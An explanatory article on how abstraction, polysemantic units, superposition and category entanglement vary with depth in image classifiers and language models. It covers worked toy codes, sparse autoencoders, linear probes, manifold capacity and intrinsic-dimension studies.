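# How abstraction and feature entanglement change across the layers of deep networks

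## What do "abstract" and "entangled" mean for a layer?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Researchers usually describe the early layers as representing simple properties of the input, such as edges or individual words, and the later layers as representing more abstract ones, such as object categories or the topic of a passage. They often add that features become more entangled with depth, because single units deep in a network respond to several unrelated things at once. This claim is ambiguous because "entangled" has at least three meanings in the literature, and a layer can be entangled in one sense but not the others.

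### Layers, units and features

Each unit in a layer has a value for a given input, called its activation. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a channel, which contains the responses of one small filter as it slides across the whole image. If we reduce each channel to one number, such as its average response, a layer of 512 units gives 512 numbers per input. These numbers form a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional activation space with one axis per unit. Because networks have different numbers of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

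A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a curved edge" or "is in French". A stricter definition is hard to come by. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks trained on artificial data, considered three definitions and settled, without much attachment, on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, ask instead for a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and affects what the model does with it. In practice most measurements take that structure to be a direction. If feature i has direction wᵢ and takes the value fᵢ on some input, the layer's activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum:

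h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Decent evidence supports this view. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation vectors for the first two pictures roughly added up to the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The view is still an approximation, since some language models lay out the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures.

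The individual axes of activation space matter in some parts of a network but not others. In many layers, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero. This makes the unit axes special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. The main example of a space without a privileged basis is the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. If you rotated all its axes and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave the same, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything.

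The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it, and its effective receptive field is the smaller part that affects it appreciably. Neurons in the visual system also have receptive fields, and many measurements of the effects of depth compare network layers with the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition in primates. The chain runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to short oriented edges, many in V4 to the curvature of an object's boundary, and those in IT to complex shapes. Receptive fields grow along the chain, and *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives their sizes as 0.5–2 degrees of visual angle in V1 (near the centre of gaze), 2–10 in V4 and 10–30 in IT. The activity of IT neurons distinguishes objects from one another despite changes in position,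 size, pose and background.

### Abstraction

That tolerance is close to what people mean when they call a layer abstract. A representation is more abstract the more it keeps what matters for a category or a meaning while ignoring detail at the level of pixels or tokens (the words and word-pieces that a language model reads). *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) already repeats the standard account, in which deeper levels build object parts out of edges and other sub-parts, and the resulting features are generally more invariant (less sensitive to irrelevant changes).

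A layer can make a category easy to read without discarding other information. *Representation Learning* (2012) treats invariance and disentangling as separate goals. An invariant feature has lost its sensitivity to some kind of variation, whereas a disentangled representation keeps that variation but encodes it separately. The brain seems to do a lot of disentangling. In macaques, researchers can still decode the orientation of edges from activity in IT, at the far end of the ventral stream, according to *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*. So low-level detail in a late layer doesn't prove that the layer isn't abstract.

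*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a more exact measure. Imagine a network that sees red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average activation vector for red circles from the average for red squares gives the direction of "shape" among red things, and the same subtraction for blue things gives a second direction. The abstraction score α for shape is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it equals 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Colour can still be fully decodable from the activations when α = 1, because the score only requires the shape direction to be the same for both colours.

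The score α predicts how well a linear classifier trained to tell squares from circles on red examples alone will do on blue ones. Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the classifier's error rate on blue examples is about Φ(−sα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures how far apart the blue squares and blue circles lie relative to their scatter. If s = 2, the classifier gets about 2% of blue examples wrong when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and half when α is 0, the same as guessing.

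### Three things that "entangled" can mean

Entanglement, in its general sense, means that a layer does not represent features or categories separately. The three kinds differ in what the layer does not separate.

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Polysemanticity is entanglement within a single unit. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation alter the model's behaviour with respect to each concept, which a study that only records responses does not test. Whether features are unrelated is partly a human judgement, since a unit may track a coherent quantity that people have no name for and so appear to respond to unrelated features. In language models, some neurons fire for the word "bank" whether it refers to money or to a river. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues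 that these neurons encode the form of the word, so they are not evidence that the layer has compressed several concepts together.

A layer as a whole is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so with more than m features some of the directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder can read each feature's value back to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, a plane with a thousand arrows drawn in it would count as storing a thousand features. An older sense of the word, which Klindt and colleagues trace to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, requires only that the representation of "A and B" be the sum of the representations of A and of B. The elephant and the pink ball would satisfy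 this even in a layer with more dimensions than features.

Category entanglement describes how a layer represents categories of input. Each dog image gives one point in the layer's activation space, and the points for all dog images form a cloud, which neuroscientists call the category's manifold. Categories are entangled in a layer when no simple boundary separates their clouds. According to the untangling hypothesis in vision science, the brain's visual areas turn entangled clouds into linearly separable ones, which a flat boundary can divide.

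Entanglement can be measured in several ways. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) uses the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of a point belongs to the same class, where near neighbours are much more likely to be chosen than far ones. The measure is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over points, and a high value means the classes are entangled. Manifold capacity, which *Neural population geometry* (2021) reviews, measures how many categories a linear readout could tell apart in a representation. The two measures can disagree. A class that forms several tight, widely separated clusters has low entanglement by the first measure, because each point's near neighbours belong to its own class, but a single flat boundary may be unable to separate it from the other classes.

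### Two small codes, worked through

Two neurons are enough to show that the three kinds come apart. Let a and b be two features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and let a layer store them like this:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2  neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

The direction of a is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction of b is (0.71, −0.71). Their inner product is zero, so both features can be recovered exactly. The sum of the two neurons' activations divided by √2 gives a, and their difference divided by √2 gives b. Yet each neuron responds to both features. Shi and colleagues use this case, a 45-degree rotation of a layer with one neuron per feature, to argue that polysemanticity is a property of the coordinate system. Rotating the axes back removes it without changing what the layer stores.

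Two neurons can represent three features, a, b and c, with directions at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −1/2. For any three unit-length directions in a plane, at least one pair has an inner product of size 1/2 or more, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. This layer is in superposition. Taking the inner product of the activation vector with a feature's direction and applying a ReLU gives a reading of that feature. If only a is present, with value 1, the three inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact.

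| Features present (value 1) | Rotated code, two features: neurons 1 and 2 | 120-degree code, three features: neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| b | 0.71, −0.71 | −0.5, 0.87 |
| c | (no such feature) | −0.5, −0.87 |
| a and b | 1.41, 0 | 0.5, 0.87 |
| a, b and c | (no such feature) | 0, 0 |

The 120-degree code fits a third feature into the plane, but its readings become inaccurate when features occur together. With a and b both present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identify the right features but at half their strength. With all three present, the vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. In wide layers, the overlap between directions can be much smaller. The bound that gives a worst overlap of 1/2 for three directions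 in a plane gives only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions.

The table also shows that whether a neuron appears to respond to one feature or several depends on how its responses are counted. Labeling neurons only by the inputs that activate them most would make neuron 2 of the rotated code look like a clean detector of a, because b lowers its activation. In the 120-degree code, the same method would find one clean neuron for a and one for b, and would miss c, which lowers both. If strong responses in either direction count, three of the four neurons respond strongly to more than one feature, and whether neuron 1 of the 120-degree code does too depends on the threshold. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, superposition forces features to share neurons, but labeling neurons only by their highest activations can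 miss this sharing.

Categories can be well separated even when neurons are polysemantic or features are in superposition. If images in category one contain a and images in category two contain b, the two groups gather around (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated code, and the line where neuron 2 equals zero divides them. In the 120-degree code they gather around (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), and a line divides them there too. But if images in category one contain exactly one of a and b, while images in category two contain both or neither, each category occupies two opposite corners of a square in the rotated code. No straight line separates them, even though the neurons and feature directions are the same as before.

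### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy example the feature directions are known in advance. In a trained network they are not, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a long list of candidate features, the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. It has an encoder and a decoder:

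- **Encoder:** entry i takes the value fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the activation vector, eᵢ is a learned direction and bᵢ a learned offset. Most entries come out as zero, and the short list of non-zero values is the sparse code.
- **Decoder:** the reconstruction is x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ, a weighted sum of the dictionary's own directions dᵢ plus a constant.

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which adds to the loss for every active entry. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny values and long directions. For the 120-degree code, the ideal solution has three entries whose encoder and decoder directions are the three feature directions. It rebuilds the activations exactly as long as features appear one at a time. Even here, the penalty introduces a small error. If the true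 value of a feature is t, the loss is lowest when the estimate is t − λ/2, so the method systematically understates how active features are. Newer designs avoid this, for example by keeping the k largest entries and dropping the penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many of the entries were far easier to interpret than single neurons. They studied only the middle layer, partly because they expected abstract features there, so they did not compare layers. Repeating the same measurement at every layer of a network requires many dictionaries. The Gemma Scope collection provides more than 400, covering every layer of two of Google's open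 Gemma 2 models.

The size of a dictionary is not a count of the layer's features, because the researcher chooses the size beforehand. In the largest of the Claude dictionaries, about 65% of the entries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A readable dictionary also doesn't prove superposition. A sparse autoencoder run on the rotated two-feature code could return two clean directions from two polysemantic neurons, although that layer has exactly as many features as dimensions. The entries can also differ from the features that the network itself uses, because the penalty is lower when one entry represents a frequent combination, such as "red triangle", than when "red" and "triangle" activate separately.

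### What a claim about depth has to specify

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) is a typical example of the claim. It compares two late stages of a ResNet, a widely used convolutional image classifier, and finds that channels in the later stage score higher on an index of polysemanticity, with a median above the earlier stage's 75th percentile. It attributes this to deep layers packing complex concepts into fewer neurons through techniques such as superposition. But polysemantic units don't imply that a layer has more features than units, as the rotated code shows. Two stages are also weak evidence of a trend.

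We can therefore say whether entanglement grows with depth only after specifying the kind of entanglement and the basis in which we measure it. Analyzing individual units makes sense where a layer has a privileged basis, as in the channels of an image network, but much less sense in a residual stream, where researchers have to look for learned directions. Switching between these methods from an early layer to a late one would produce a spurious trend.

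The choice of measure can matter just as much. In the simplest case of superposition, one neuron's activation rises for one feature and falls for another. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 95% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A study that uses linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations) could therefore report that a layer has lost half of a feature's variance when the feature is almost fully recoverable. Wider layers also have room for more features without overlap, so a count of features means little unless it is divided by the layer's number of dimensions.

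One claim precise enough to test is that, in a given network, the share of channels that respond strongly to two or more unrelated object categories increases from relative depth 0 to relative depth 1, counting both rises and falls in activation as responses. Any part of this claim could be changed, but a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for another without further evidence.

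## Does abstraction grow steadily with depth?

In a trained image classifier, categories generally become easier to separate with depth, but much of the improvement comes late, and the last layers often discard information that the training labels do not require. In language models, the most useful layers for general tasks tend to be in the middle. This evidence comes from whole layers, so it is relevant to abstraction and category entanglement but does not show what single units do.

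### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to find out what information a layer makes available. Researchers freeze the network, record one layer's activations on labelled inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations alone. The classifier's accuracy shows how close the categories are to being linearly separable at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

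The curve can rise because later layers can make information about the image easier to extract, even though they compute their output from earlier layers and so cannot add information that those layers lacked. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, compare this to encryption. An encrypted image carries as much information as the original, but a simple decoder without the key can extract almost none of it.

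Probe accuracy does not rise steadily with depth. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probed a 19-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The probe passed 95% of its final accuracy at the seventh layer, and the remaining layers added very little.

### When a feature becomes readable

Probes for labelled categories miss the many properties that a network represents without ever having labels for them. Fel and colleagues therefore made the features themselves the target. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and decomposed the activations of its penultimate layer into a dictionary of 10,000 features, about five times the number of units. For each feature, they then measured how much a linear probe could recover of its value at each depth. The complexity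 score is

K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)/n

where Iₗ is the information about the feature that a linear probe can extract at depth l. A high K means a complex feature.

Suppose there are 16 depths and I runs from 0 to 1. A feature that is fully readable from the start has K = 0, and one that becomes readable only at the end has K = 15/16, or about 0.94. Because K averages over depth, it does not identify the block where a feature first appears. For example, K is 0.5 both for a feature that is half readable everywhere and for one that is unreadable in the first eight blocks and fully readable in the last eight.

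To interpret the scores, Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest features responded to colours (grass, sky, sea), lines, blurred backgrounds and, less predictably, watermarks. Features of intermediate complexity responded to low-quality images, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no category for people. The most complex included features for ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. This is roughly the order that the standard account of depth predicts.

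But all 10,000 features come from the same late layer, so the layer that ought to be most abstract also represents the colour of the sky. This is partly because each block of a ResNet adds its own output to a copy of its input. From about the third block onward, the copied signal held nearly all the information about the 100 simplest features, and later blocks changed it little. For the 100 most complex, the copied signal and the blocks' own computations built up each feature gradually. In this network, later layers add complex features and keep the simple ones.

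Simple features, those with low K, also contributed more to the network's classifications on average. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, meaning that they became readable at earlier layers. Complex features tended to appear later in training (correlation close to 0.5).

The study's dictionary comes from the end of the network, so it omits any feature that middle layers represent and later layers discard. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that K overstates a feature's complexity if, at some stage in the network, the feature is present but not linearly readable. Their results also come from a single network.

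### Category manifolds and capacity

Probe accuracy is hard to compare across layers of different widths, since points are easier to separate in a space with more dimensions. Manifold capacity corrects for this by dividing the number of categories that can be separated by the number of neurons. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues consider a layer of N neurons in which P categories each form a manifold. They assign each category at random to one of two groups and look for a flat boundary with one group entirely on each side. When N and P are large, such a boundary almost always exists if P is below αN and almost never exists if P is above αN. The critical ratio α is the capacity, and a low value means the categories are highly entangled.

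The capacity is at most 2, which it reaches when every manifold has shrunk to a single point. It is 2/M if each manifold is a random collection of M unrelated points, and 1/(D + ½) if each fills a whole D-dimensional subspace. In the subspace case, a layer of 4,096 neurons could separate about 50 categories of dimension 80, or about 200 of dimension 20. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes how to measure capacity directly, by finding the smallest subspace in which the projected manifolds are still separable. Cohen and colleagues mostly used a formula from statistical physics, which agreed well with direct measurement.

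Capacity rose with depth in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. At the pixels, it was barely above the value for random points, and by the last layers it was about ten times that value. Most of the increase came in the last layers. In AlexNet, the effective dimension of a category's manifold fell from above 80 to about 20, and its radius, relative to the distance between categories, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The same architecture with random weights showed very little improvement, so training accounts for most of the effect.

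The manifold properties that affect capacity do not all improve at every layer. The manifolds' dimension rose in the intermediate layers before it fell. Cohen and colleagues traced part of this to the ReLU, which usually raises dimension but shrinks the radius and makes the category centres less alike. Pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, lowers dimension and radius but usually makes the centres more alike. Dimension matters most for capacity overall. When Cohen and colleagues replaced the manifolds with balls that had the measured dimension but the pixel-level radius, capacity was still about 90% of its full value in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

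A second measure, the ratio of the spread of activations within each class to the spread between classes, changes more smoothly with depth. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that in deep linear networks this ratio shrinks by at least a roughly constant factor per layer, and finds a similar pattern in trained networks with ReLUs. This is compatible with a late rise in capacity. Large manifolds have a capacity close to that of random points, so a steady contraction may raise capacity noticeably only once the manifolds have become fairly small.

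Early layers also do some untangling that doesn't show up when manifolds are built from whole-object categories. When Cohen and colleagues built manifolds from shifted copies of one image, the manifolds' dimension dropped sharply at the first convolutional layer. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, used this kind of separation as a training objective. They trained three stages of a network independently, each to maximise a version of capacity over image regions sized in proportion to its receptive fields. Each manifold was a short artificial video of a single image as it shifted, changed size and varied in brightness. Each stage can therefore do some untangling at a scale its receptive fields allow.

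### Intrinsic dimension rises, then falls

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the points without much loss. A long curved thread in a 512-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). If μ is the second distance divided by the first, then in d dimensions the probability that μ exceeds t is t⁻ᵈ, so the median of μ is 2^(1/d). The median is 2 for a line, about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.007 in a hundred. With N points, the best estimate is d = N / Σ ln μᵢ. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because the ratios are all close to 1, and Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

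"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" (Ansuini et al., 2019) estimates how many variables are needed to describe the activations in each layer of 14 convolutional networks. For images from single ImageNet categories, this dimension rose to a peak of 100–120 at a relative depth of 0.2–0.4 in the VGG and ResNet families and then declined. AlexNet had a weaker peak. For images from all categories together, the dimension in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer mistakes on new images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error).

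The late decline in dimension depends on learning real categories. The profile was nearly flat in untrained networks, and in a small network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, the dimension grew in the second half. Detecting the decline also depends on using a nonlinear estimate. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, principal component analysis, which fits flat subspaces, gave about 200 dimensions, compared with 18 from the neighbour method. The principal component profile also looked much the same before and after training.

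The early rise in dimension does not necessarily mean that the first layers add content. Ansuini and colleagues shifted the brightness of each handwritten digit image by a large random amount, which stretched the data along one irrelevant direction and reduced the dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A small network still classified the digits with about 98% accuracy, but the dimension now rose and then fell across its layers, whereas the same network on the original digits had no early rise. They attribute the rise to early layers removing dominant but irrelevant variation such as brightness, which reveals the other dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect as a measurement problem, since a manifold stretched far enough along one coordinate will look one-dimensional whatever its true dimension. In that paper's synthetic data, the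 dimension fell at every layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, found striking differences between architectures in how the dimension changes across layers.

Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure the number of features a layer represents. If a layer represented a thousand features with only ten active on any input, its intrinsic dimension would be around ten. The hump in these profiles is therefore not direct evidence for or against superposition.

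### Transformers and the middle layers

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it has no fixed set of categories to separate. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of five 32-layer models, using the activation at the last token of 20-token passages. In four of the models, the dimension peaked between roughly layer 7 and layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second, usually smaller peak near the final layer. Shuffling the words in the passages removed the main peak.

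Probes for a sentence's length or the presence of a particular word became less accurate around the onset of the peak. Probes for grammatical word order, semantically odd words and a plausible order of events reached their best accuracy, or close to it, during the peak and mostly stayed there afterwards. Abstraction in these models thus develops over a limited range of layers and then levels off. Probes for particular words tended to regain accuracy after the peak, probably because predicting the next token again requires information about concrete words.

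In Ansuini and colleagues' image classifiers, the dimension falls as the layers near the output categories, whereas in these language models it is high when abstract information becomes readable. The dimension alone therefore can't measure abstraction. The choice of method may also affect the results. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues found semantic information where the dimension was at a low point, but it averaged over tokens and classified by nearest neighbours.

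In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as summaries of text and scored them on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

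They also measured prompt entropy, which is low when the token vectors in a passage lie mostly along a few directions. In Pythia, entropy dipped in the middle layers, the same region where Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension. Both results can hold because prompt entropy compares tokens within a passage, while intrinsic dimension compares the final tokens of thousands of passages. The words of one passage may become more alike while different passages spread out in more directions.

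Skean and colleagues attribute the advantage of middle layers to training models to predict the next item. On ImageNet, four vision transformers trained in other ways improved up to their last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle. But the middle layers also did better in BERT, which does not predict the next word. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) note that the advantage also appears in image models with supervised training. Their experiments on vision transformers point to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training images and the images in the new task, as the main reason deep layers do worse. ImageNet is close to what many vision models train on, so a test on it may show little of this effect.

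Probing results also depend on the location within a layer. A transformer layer first mixes information between tokens by attention, then processes each token separately in a feed-forward network. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the layer's output, the usual practice, was worse than probing inside it. The best place to probe was the activation within the feed-forward network when the distribution shift was strong, and the normalised output of attention when it was weak.

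Comparing the best intermediate layer with the last one favours the middle, since there are many intermediate layers to choose from and only one last layer. Choosing the layer by a rule fixed in advance is fairer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) proposes using an activation at 100% of depth for vision models and a normalised signal at 60% for language models. Both rules improved results in most evaluations. The benefit for vision models grew as the new task became less like the training data, which suggests that the last layer still contains useful information that its output makes hard to read.

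Multilingual models also suggest that abstraction can decline toward the end. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the representations of different languages grew more similar until about three-quarters of the way through such models, then became less similar. The first and last layers seem to deal with a particular language, and the layers in between with what the text means.

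### How the last layers compress

Image classifiers separate classes most fully by discarding differences within each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described the extreme case, which they called neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The capacity of the class manifolds then approaches its limit of 2.

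The collapse applies to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it does not hold on test images for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings networks with more collapse on the training set performed worse on new images or new tasks.

Masarczyk and colleagues found that this compression can occupy a large part of a network. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes separable. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, begin where a probe reaches 95% of the final accuracy.

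| Network | Training data (classes) | Layer where the tunnel begins |
|---|---|---|
| 13-layer fully connected network | CIFAR-10 (10) | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 (10) | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 (10) | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 29 |

Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Inside the tunnel, the clusters tightened and moved apart. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the rank of the activations, roughly the number of dimensions in which they vary appreciably, dropped to about the number of classes. To test what the tunnel discards, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these unfamiliar classes usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell.

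The size of this loss depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and compared probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets at the penultimate layer with accuracy at the best layer. In 39 networks, the penultimate layer kept less than 80% of the best accuracy, which they call a strong tunnel. The loss was negligible in four. More training classes did most to reduce the loss. Higher resolution also helped, as did randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which raised the average share of accuracy kept from 64% to 78%. Excess parameters, which Masarczyk and colleagues had blamed for the loss, played a minor role.

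Harun and colleagues tested widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. Results from CIFAR-10 therefore provide little evidence about larger models. Fel and colleagues also studied ResNet-50, so their dictionary may lack features that the network represented in earlier layers and then dropped.

### What can still become more entangled

Entanglement between the categories that an image classifier learns falls with depth by every measure above, apart from temporary rises in manifold dimension. In language models, the distinctions of grammar and meaning that Cheng and colleagues probed become readable by the middle of the network and mostly remain so. Category entanglement can increase late in a network, but chiefly for distinctions that training did not reward, such as those between unfamiliar classes in a tunnel. So a general claim that deeper layers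 are more entangled must be about polysemantic units or superposition.

Either of those could increase even as categories become easier to separate. In the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on ten classes, the activations vary in about ten dimensions, although the layers have 512 channels. If class identity is most of what remains, there are far fewer features than dimensions, so superposition is unnecessary. But categories can be separable without monosemantic units, as in the rotated two-neuron code, so the share of polysemantic channels could still rise in the layers where the classes are easiest to tell apart.

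## Why might entanglement depend on depth?

The theory of superposition relates the amount of superposition in a single layer to how many useful features exist, how rarely each is active, and how many dimensions the layer has. All three change through a network, but their changes can have opposing effects on superposition, so the theory gives conflicting predictions about depth. Units can also become polysemantic in layers with enough dimensions to represent each feature separately, for reasons that have little to do with superposition.

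### The toy model

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover them. Each of n features fᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model works as follows:

1. **Compress.** The activation vector is h = Wf, where W has d rows and n columns and d is smaller than n. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i.
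2. **Reconstruct.** The estimate is f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). This is the same reading as in the 120-degree code, with a learned offset bᵢ added for each feature before the ReLU.
3. **Score.** The loss is Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. The importance Iᵢ represents how much the task suffers when the network gets feature i wrong.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

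The first term shrinks as the model represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear model, representing extra features never lowers the first term by more than the overlap raises the second. The model therefore represents only the d most important features, at right angles to each other, however sparse the features are.

The ReLU makes much of the overlap harmless. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the false reading for feature j is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ). With bⱼ = 0, this is zero whenever the overlap wⱼ·wᵢ is negative. A slightly negative bⱼ also removes false readings from small positive overlaps, although it weakens the reading of j when j is present. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active together. As features become rarer, the probability of this falls much faster than the probability that any one feature is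 active.

The one-neuron code, whose activation rises for one feature and falls for another, works better when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues compare it with a neuron that stores only one of the features and always reports the other as absent. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the dedicated neuron has an average squared error of p. The shared neuron errs only when both features are present, and its average squared error is 2p², which is lower than p when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. If the dedicated neuron's readout instead guesses the missing feature's average value, sharing has a lower error only when p is below 1/3.

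Training finds such solutions. When models with two dimensions were trained on five features of varying importance, the model whose features were always active kept the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a similar result for a variant that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and makes all features equally important. If each feature is active with probability p, a model without superposition can reduce the loss by an amount of order pd. With cubes and very rare features (p below about 1/d³), superposition reduces it by an amount of order pd³. The advantage disappears as p approaches 1. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not establish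 how rare features in a real layer would have to be for superposition to help.

### Estimating interference

When a layer stores many features as unit directions wᵢ, the reading for feature i is its true value plus fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) from every other active feature j, where fⱼ is the value of feature j. If the directions are roughly random in d dimensions, the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ averages zero and its square averages 1/d. With k other features active at value 1, the contributions partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(k/d). For 10 such features in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.14, compared with a true signal of 1.

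Suppose the network treats any reading above 1/2 as a feature being present. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, an inactive feature crosses this threshold about once in 6,000 inputs, so a layer storing 10,000 features would make one or two false detections per input. With 20 active features instead of 10, it would make almost 60. With 10 active features and 1,024 dimensions, it would make about one every 500 inputs. The number of false detections changes steeply with the number of active features and the number of dimensions, but only in proportion to the number of stored features.

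*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives limits for this kind of recovery when features are either present or absent. If the feature directions are well spread and the k active features form a random set, a ReLU readout can identify all of them for k up to the order of d/log n. For the worst possible set, the limit is only about √d, or 23 when d = 512, because the overlaps can add up instead of cancelling.

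Because of these limits, a layer can represent more features when each one is rarely active. If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, a layer with n features has about pn active at once. A layer that can handle 10 active features at once therefore has room for about 1,000 features that each occur on 1% of inputs, or 10,000 that each occur on 0.1%.

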